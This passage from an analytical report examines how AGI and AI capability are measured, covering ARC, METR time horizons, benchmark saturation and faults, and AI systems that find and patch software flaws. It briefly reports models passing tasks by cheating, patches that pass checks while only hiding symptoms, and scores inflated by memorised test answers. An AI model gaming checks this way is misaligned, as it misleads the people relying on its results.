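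*Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, turns the idea into a test that can be run. Its complexity measure counts running time as well as program length, which makes it computable. The test uses only environments in which the agent's actions always continue to matter and random behaviour earns an average reward of zero. It starts with short sessions in simple environments. The sessions gradually get longer, and the environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate of the agent's intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs.

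Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on people in 2011. Q-learning, a basic algorithm for learning by trial and error, scored about as well as the human volunteers. The simplifications may partly explain this, because environments that are simple to program give people few opportunities to use their strengths. Even so, a test that gives people and Q-learning similar scores cannot be used to recognise strong AGI.

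### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, criticised the whole practice of measuring skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, so a high level of skill may reflect the developer's effort. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

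generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system had before it began to learn the task, and experience is the relevant information it got while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond what the system could have prepared for. Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and become equally good at maintaining a new type of scanner, but the first needs ten examples and the second needs 10,000. A test of skill would rate them equally, but Chollet's definition would rate the first higher.

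This is closer to what the hospital wants from an agent that must deal with unforeseen faults. However, Chollet's exact definitions also use Kolmogorov-style complexity, so a tester cannot calculate them. His practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to keep the denominator roughly constant. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object.

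With a commercial model, the tester usually cannot know how much relevant knowledge the model already had. If the agent quickly learns to maintain the scanner, it may be an efficient learner, or its training data may have included the manual. The hospital could invent a device for the test, but the device would still resemble real ones to some degree. The hospital also needs to require a minimum level of skill, because an agent can learn very efficiently from a handful of examples and still not be good enough to be trusted with a drug pump.

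### Testing ten human abilities

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. For example, they distinguish a system that someone could train for any task from one that already performs many specified tasks. Chollet's definition is about the ability to learn. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests what a system can already do, although its list of abilities includes learning.

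"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over many decades by looking at which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

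| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A system could score 90% overall but zero on storing long-term memories, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. A hospital agent with this defect might reinstall an update every month because it had forgotten that the update stopped the label printers.

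Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Adding up the scores does not fit this comparison, because if the weakest ability set the limit, the overall score should be closer to the lowest score than to the sum. By that standard, GPT-5 would get zero. The weights within each ability are equally open to dispute. Planning is worth 1%, the same as keeping a musical beat. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable, but the choice matters a great deal to a hospital, which needs an agent that can plan and does not need it to keep a beat.

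A more basic problem with using a theory of human abilities is that its categories describe how test scores correlate in people. Someone who does well on a short reasoning test can usually remember the next day what he worked out. The test is useful partly because examiners can infer something about a person's other abilities from a good score. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination no well-educated adult has. For a machine with such an uneven profile, researchers would have to establish those correlations again before the hospital could infer anything about one ability from a good score on another.

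Testers also have to decide how to treat workarounds. A developer can compensate for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very large amount of text to read each time, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues say these methods hide a weakness, and that rereading everything does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A replacement test would measure only whether the agent did the job, regardless of method. This seems the better test for a hospital, provided the trial lasts long enough for the weakness to show.

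Hendrycks and colleagues give example tasks but do not treat any fixed set of questions as sufficient, because developers may train their systems on it. They advise testers to rephrase questions and use new ones. Testers also grade many of the answers themselves, so two testers can reach different totals for the same system. The ten abilities do not include resisting manipulation or staying within authorised limits, so even a perfect total would leave out most of what the hospital needs.

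### Starting without any knowledge

*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Matej Šprogar, 2025) proposes testing systems that start with no knowledge of the world, because nobody knows what a commercial model learned during training. Its Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB) sends a system a stream of ten-digit patterns of zeros and ones, and the system has to predict the next pattern. To pass, a system must meet all twelve requirements. One of them concerns generalisation. The system sees several patterns that move one place to the right at each step, and must then predict the movement of a pattern it has never seen.

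Šprogar concedes three limits. First, several requirements cover an unlimited number of cases, so a finite test can only sample them. AGITB repeats each test that involves random inputs 5,000 times and allows no failures, but by the rule of three, a system that passes could still fail in up to 0.06% of such trials. Second, a single, easily understood test cannot always capture a whole requirement, so AGITB uses several simple tests to cover each other's gaps. Third, an outside performance score cannot reliably distinguish adaptability from optimisation for the task, so AGITB compares copies of the same system that have had different experiences.

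These measures are not enough to prevent cheating. Šprogar built a learner from ordinary components, including a small neural network and a built-in preference for explaining changes as movements of the whole pattern. He adjusted it in response to its failures until it passed all twelve tests, although he does not consider it intelligent in any meaningful sense. The tests cannot detect such built-in knowledge because every copy of the system has it. Šprogar concludes that a pass is meaningful only if the developers did not know the tests, and he knows of no system that has passed that way.

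A failed test is also hard to interpret. Šprogar hypothesizes that general intelligence needs the twelve requirements, but has not proved it. One requirement is that every input leaves a permanent trace, which he admits no system with a fixed amount of memory can satisfy exactly. Another is that a system starts without knowledge. Large language models violate the spirit of this requirement because they acquire knowledge in training. The hospital wants an agent that already knows a lot about networks, so it would have little reason to reject one for starting with knowledge.

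### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

All of these tests involve a choice of tasks or environments. Majumdar argues that this is unavoidable and that the statement "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies four things. They are the family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. His definition has nine conditions. One of them, breadth, requires that

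Pr(score on a task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the pass mark, δ is the share of failures allowed and the tester draws tasks at random from the stated distribution.

Majumdar is right that the result can depend on the distribution. If the hospital agent is excellent at restoring backups and poor at tracing intruders, it will meet the breadth condition when nearly all the tasks are backups and fail it when half of them are intrusions. His proof uses an extreme case in which two distributions each contain a single task, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly.

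Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy the property. He adds a task that the agent always fails and makes it a proportion η of all tasks. The failure rate is then at least η, so the agent no longer meets the breadth condition if η is greater than δ. But this change is small only if δ is small. If the condition allows 5% failures, the added task must make up more than 5% of all tasks.

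A small change in the task distribution is enough to make an agent fail the condition when it is already at the limit, but an agent with some margin is safer than Majumdar suggests. He measures the difference between two distributions by the largest change in the probability of any group of tasks, so a change of η can raise the failure rate by at most η. If the agent fails 1% of tasks and the limit is 5%, a change of four percentage points or less cannot make it fail the condition.

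His robustness theorem has a similar mistake. He claims that a guarantee fails if a change to the tasks lowers performance on any nonzero share of them. But the guarantee allows performance to drop on a share δ of tasks, so a change that affects 1% of tasks does not break a guarantee that allows 5%. The proof works only when δ is zero.

According to another theorem, no finite sample of tasks can settle whether an agent meets the definition under every possible distribution. The proof compares a distribution without the bad task to one in which the bad task makes up more than δ of the total. If δ is 5%, a random sample of 300 tasks would miss the bad one less than once in four million times, so a tester could easily tell the two distributions apart. No sample can reliably separate an agent just below the limit from one just above it, but that is true of any test with a threshold, such as a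 blood test.

An attacker can change the distribution far more than this, because he can send the agent only the task it fails. Majumdar correctly shows that if a tester considers every possible distribution over a finite set of tasks, the only average score the tester can guarantee is the agent's score on its worst task. Majumdar's definition also requires the agent to keep to constraints, but it allows a certain share of violations. If the share is 1% and the agent handles one task an hour, it could break a rule about 88 times a year and still count as AGI. Majumdar also claims that no program can certify AGI from an agent's code, but that claim concerns what mathematical proof can do.

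He also rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition. People differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or accepted way to combine the results. Human ability also depends on circumstances, since people are poor at large calculations and good at problems their environment has prepared them for.

People differ, so the phrase "comparable to a human" is too vague to test on its own. A hospital can make it precise by naming the people, the tasks, the tools and the time allowed. The result depends on those choices but can still be measured, just as a car's speed can be measured relative to the road. Human ability is also limited to certain kinds of task, but this doesn't prevent a comparison, because people and AI systems can attempt the same tasks.

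Suppose the hospital collects 200 serious network incidents that occurred elsewhere after the developer finished training the model. Each one surprised the people who handled it. The hospital recreates the incidents in a replica of its network and gives each to the agent and to an experienced administrator, with the same tools and an hour to solve it. A panel judges the solutions without knowing who produced them. The agent succeeds in 170 cases and the administrators in 160.

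The agent's success rate is five percentage points higher. If the hospital treats the two sets of results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about two points worse to twelve points better. This would be good evidence that the agent is comparable to the administrators on incidents like these, as long as the 200 cases are representative and the panel's judgements are sound. It would also be evidence about unforeseen problems, to the extent that they resemble recent ones. If the hospital later installs surgical robots and none of the 200 incidents involved them, it will need a new comparison.

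## What do current tests of general ability measure, and where do they stop?

Recreating 200 incidents in a replica network would be expensive, so a hospital would probably begin with published test results. By the autumn of 2026, the leading models had near-perfect scores on some of the hardest public tests.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzle test, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a board and can act on it, but gets no instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only the most basic knowledge of the world, and people can solve all of them.

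A player's score depends on whether they finish and how many actions they need. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Suppose the median player needs 40 actions to discover that a blue tile opens a door and go through it. An agent that needs 400 also finishes the level, but it scores lower because it learned less from each action.

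OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. One probable reason the average is below 100% is that the baseline leaves out players who never finished a level.

GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize tried two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort.

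| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary.

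OpenAI had described the effect of these features in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm that the harness matters. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

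Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW made the same mistake in its launch coverage, then acknowledged and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But a hospital would run a model with memory software. If the hospital used OpenAI's, the higher score would be a better guide to how the model would perform there. In Sifakis's notation, the harness is part of the context C, so the test result applies to C[S].

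Astra also learned quickly. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought an AI might need far more exploration even if it solved a game. The result is good evidence that Astra can work out some unfamiliar systems from very little experience, as the hospital agent would have to when it met a fault that no manual describes.

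ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to a full score. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. A hospital network is less predictable, and the people who run it may disagree about the goal. Exploring is also much safer in a game, where pressing the wrong button wastes one action. An agent that tries a command on the hospital's network to learn what it does could stop a drug pump.

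### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it may process. An automatic check determines whether each attempt succeeded, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.

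The last step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A standard form is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task and k describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives a chance of 80%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for several models, using METR's data as they stood in early October 2026.

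| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has double the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. The 80% horizon matters more to a hospital that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and even at that horizon the agent fails one task in five.

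METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. For Opus 4.6, h is 720 minutes and P(70) is 0.8, which makes k about 0.6. The fitted curve then reaches 90% at about 18 minutes and 99% at about 19 seconds. The 19-second figure is a rough extrapolation rather than a measurement, since it depends entirely on the shape of the curve far from the 50% point. Still, it shows that a hospital can learn little from a 12-hour horizon about jobs that the agent must almost never get wrong.

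An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A hospital could let the agent retry the tasks with mixed results, provided that something could recognise a good result, but retrying would not help with the tasks it always fails.

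METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who has run the same hospital's network for ten years would finish many jobs there faster, because he knows which server the pharmacy depends on. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

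The method held up reasonably well when METR changed its details. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and different software for running them. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

A more serious problem was that the tasks became too easy for the models. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds on nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so one or two results on the longest tasks can change the estimate substantially. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

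The same thing happened with much shorter tasks. *Think Fast* was a set of problems for measuring what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra solved nearly all of them, so the estimate of its 50% horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

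Models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This works well when a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to become clear.

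Hospital work includes both kinds of task, and an agent's success at restoring backups is weak evidence that it would know when to disconnect a pump controller during an operation.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He says OpenAI's own task horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason not to use METR's figures to forecast workplace performance. It does not make the measurements wrong, because the two sets of figures describe different tasks, and METR had already warned that its tasks were cleaner than real work.

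### Answering easy questions every time

Google DeepMind and other Google researchers took the opposite approach in November 2026 and tested models on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions in 20 categories, some with pictures. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

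The questions come in 136 families, each with four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that was simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a wrong answer by a leading model look absurd. They scored models with three measures. Pass@1, the usual score, is the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt. Family pass@4 measures a model's best performance by giving it credit if it can succeed within several attempts. Family pass⁴ requires the model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the related versions.

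The best five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, and the best of them reached 92.4%. Some smaller, faster models did far worse. The model with the largest gap scored 80.1 percentage points lower on family pass⁴ than on family pass@4, so it could solve nearly every family but few of them reliably.

Small error rates add up in the same way when an agent does a long job. Suppose a night's maintenance at the hospital takes 50 steps, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will finish the night without a mistake only 36% of the time. A good agent may do better by noticing and correcting some of its errors. Humanity's First Exam cannot measure performance on long jobs, because each question allows only one reply and no tools. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that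 the results would reflect the model and not its harness.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. This would matter to a hospital that wanted its agent to read a photograph of a control panel. If the agent worked only from text logs, the overall score would probably understate its ability.

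The scores overstate how often a model fails on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots. They included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. However, developers can now work on those weak spots. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that the leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months, and invites the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

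If the families were a random sample of such tasks and a model passed all 136, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate for similar families at 3/136, or about 2.2%. The exam is therefore far too small to confirm the reliability a drug pump requires.

### When a benchmark is full or faulty

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. A recent example is FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4, its hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and describes it as saturation.

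Each problem that Astra solved can establish an existence claim, as long as Astra had not seen the answer before. Fourteen months earlier, models could solve hardly any of these problems. But the score does not show how far Astra's ability exceeds what the problems require, or how Astra would compare with a stronger model that also solved nearly all of them. The test is also limited to problems whose answers a program can check. It does not measure other abilities, such as choosing which problem is worth working on or noticing that a hospital's printers have stopped because of last night's update.

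The 2025 score and the newer one come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected edition of FrontierMath after finding errors that affected 42% of problems across the benchmark, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can't explain an improvement from 5% to nearly 98%, but faulty problems could easily have caused a difference of a few points between two models.

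*Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult academic questions, also has faulty answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that about 30% of its answers in chemistry and biology are probably wrong. A model gets no marks for answering these questions correctly but full marks if it has memorised the official answers, so above a certain point a higher score is a reason for suspicion. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, removed questions that proved to be faulty or that a model could answer with a web search.

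The exam also measures calibration, which few other tests do. A well-calibrated model that is 50% confident on average should get half of its answers right. Scale Labs reported that when the exam first came out, all the models it tested got fewer than 10% of the answers right and had calibration errors above 80%, meaning that they usually gave wrong answers with high confidence. Those models are now old, but the measurement is still useful. A hospital could let an agent act alone when it was confident and call a technician when it was not, but only if the agent's confidence matched its accuracy. Scale Labs also warns that a high score on the exam would not by itself indicate AGI.

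SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

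That comes to about 82 problems out of 500. A model that wrote correct code every time could therefore score as low as 84%, and a model that remembered the original solutions could do better. One fault lowers scores and the other raises them, so the hospital could not correct for them without knowing how much each contributed. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

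Keeping test questions secret reduces the risk of leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in them. ARC Prize and Google both withhold most or all of the material they base their main scores on. A hospital, for example, has to trust whoever wrote the questions or write some of its own.

### Does the score measure the ability?

Even a test without faults or leaks may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. For example, a fair and accurately marked written exam about swimming would not identify who can swim.

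In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with the help of 29 expert reviewers. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined the abilities they wanted to measure, chose tasks and calculated scores. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. For the rest, a reader could not tell whether a two-point lead reflected a real difference or chance.

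Statistical problems in a benchmark are easier to fix than uncertainty about which ability it measures. A benchmark for "reasoning" may consist of arithmetic word problems. A model can fail one because it misread a sentence or made an arithmetic slip, and it may solve one because it recognised a familiar type of problem. Repeating the test a thousand times would make the score more precise but would not resolve this uncertainty. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the ability first, then check whether the tasks represent it and whether other abilities affect the result.

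In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a way to get more information out of existing tests. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a task demands, such as attention, logical reasoning or specialised knowledge, and had a language model use them to rate more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared these ratings with the results of 15 models to estimate how each model's chance of success fell as a particular demand increased.

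The ratings revealed some of the problems that worried Bean and colleagues. For example, a benchmark meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of specialised knowledge, so a low score did not necessarily mean poor logic. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would succeed on a question it had not yet tried. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They held up better than those from other methods when the new questions came from a different benchmark.

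This improves on a single average score. The hospital could rate the demands of its own incidents and find that a model with an excellent average is weak at one of them, such as keeping track of a long series of events. It could then test the agent on that skill. The method should also work for some incidents nobody has seen before, if they combine demands the scales already cover.

This kind of prediction is less useful for properties that must hold every time. Predictions that are right in 88% of cases are still wrong in 12%, and the rare failures may matter most. An attacker's message may also mislead an agent while demanding almost no knowledge or reasoning from it, because a phrase that no scale describes happens to have that effect.

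### Which proposed tests of AGI has Astra taken?

The AGI Society also compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It cited an independent evaluation on ARC-AGI-3 in which Astra matched or exceeded human efficiency. It also listed results in computer use, programming and professional work, many reported by OpenAI. These results were well short of saturation. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

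The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for both Turing's test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. It is reasonable to expect a newer model to do at least as well in conversation as an older one, but that is an inference, not a test result for Astra.

The society was similarly careful about a mathematical result that OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. A company's models may together have every ability on a list even if no single model has them all, and a hospital would install only one of those models.

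The society notes that Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It lists older proposals, several of which require much more than answering questions at a screen. The coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and the robot student test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten widely varied tasks, and would regard success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, referred to these tasks when he responded to Huang.

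An agent could maintain the hospital's network without being able to make coffee, so it does not need to pass the coffee test. Nils Nilsson's employment test is closer to the hospital's needs because it requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The hospital could run a small version by giving the agent a month of the administrator's work on the replica network, including routine tasks and interruptions.

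## Do tests of finding and fixing software flaws show that a system could secure others?

Much of the administrator's month would be security work. *Toward the Starting Line* (Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie, 2017) called the security of networked systems "AI-complete", an informal term for a problem as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. If that were right, only strong AGI could secure the hospital's network.

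A position paper on AGI research makes the claim in one sentence. It argues that malicious people can always misuse a tool they can access, so network security will remain an open problem as long as computers lack autonomy and some human-like awareness. This assumes that a system with autonomy and awareness would recognise misuse and refuse to take part.

A tool can limit misuse without being aware of anything, though many tools work equally well for their owner and for a thief. A drug pump with a fixed maximum dose won't deliver a larger one, no matter who is using it. Human-like awareness doesn't guarantee refusal, since attackers deceive and bribe people. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that insiders with little technical skill can do great damage because of their access, and that some mean well but make mistakes.

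Programs with no general intelligence also do a lot of security work already. A fuzzer feeds malformed input to a program until the program fails. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service launched in 2016, had helped to find and fix more than 10,000 flaws by August 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Finding that kind of flaw is not AI-complete. The whole job of securing a system might still be AI-complete if the parts that nobody has automated need general intelligence.

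The hospital's defender has to find flaws, repair them without breaking anything, notice intruders, recover from the damage they do, and judge what this work has missed. Researchers have tested the first two tasks most thoroughly.

### Finding flaws that somebody planted

To measure what share of flaws a system finds, a tester must know where the flaws are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 using copies of real open-source programs with flaws added. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, taking ideas from old ones, so that AI models could not have memorised the answers.

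In the final, seven automated systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or visibly misbehave. The semifinal results come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and the final results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
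|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 59 | 63 |
| Flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. That correction alone raised the share found from 77% to 86%. A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a hospital that installed only one of them should expect it to find a smaller share.

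Many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, it found 34 of the 63. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to language models that could infer what sort of input a program expected. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system had information linking the flaw to a particular recent change to the program, which narrowed the search considerably.

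The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, mostly because its system kept working after close competitors had stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only basic techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. A hospital also needs an agent that can work for six days without crashing, but a low score in this competition could mean either that a system was bad at finding flaws or that it broke down early.

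### Repairs that pass the checks

A repair has to close a particular flaw without breaking anything else. It is fairly easy to check that the flaw is closed, at least for the inputs known to trigger it. Showing that everything else still works would mean covering every case, and a project's own tests cover only some of them.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these tests miss. They gave two AI agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Automatic checks rebuilt the program with each agent's patch, reran the triggering input and ran the functional tests. Two reviewers then examined by hand the patches that passed. Claude Code, a general programming agent, passed the automatic checks in 53 cases, of which the reviewers rejected 20. A simple agent specialised in security passed in 57, of which they rejected 26.

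Some patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might limit the repetitions of a loop that could run forever, without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. A hospital that displayed scans with such a library might prefer the crash, because somebody would notice it.

The two best teams in the final did better, with about 84% and 79% of their patches correct. Two other teams got fewer than a third right, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two tasks. One team had no incorrect patches. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched also explain the result, and they do not conclude that the system had solved the problem.

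### Flaws in software that people use

The competing systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws, 12 of them patched. The numbers became much larger in 2026.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software and reported 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

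These percentages measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. The hospital also needs to know recall, the share of real flaws that the search reports. A search that reported one real flaw and missed a thousand would have perfect precision. Checking the reports cannot measure recall, because they omit the missed flaws.

Repair was far slower than discovery. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures reproduced by Openwall (2026). Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira, which put the rates at about 25 verified flaws and 1.5 credited repairs a day. Five months into the project, according to the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic's records listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Another 2,096 had been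 reported to the people who maintain the programs but had no confirmed fix.

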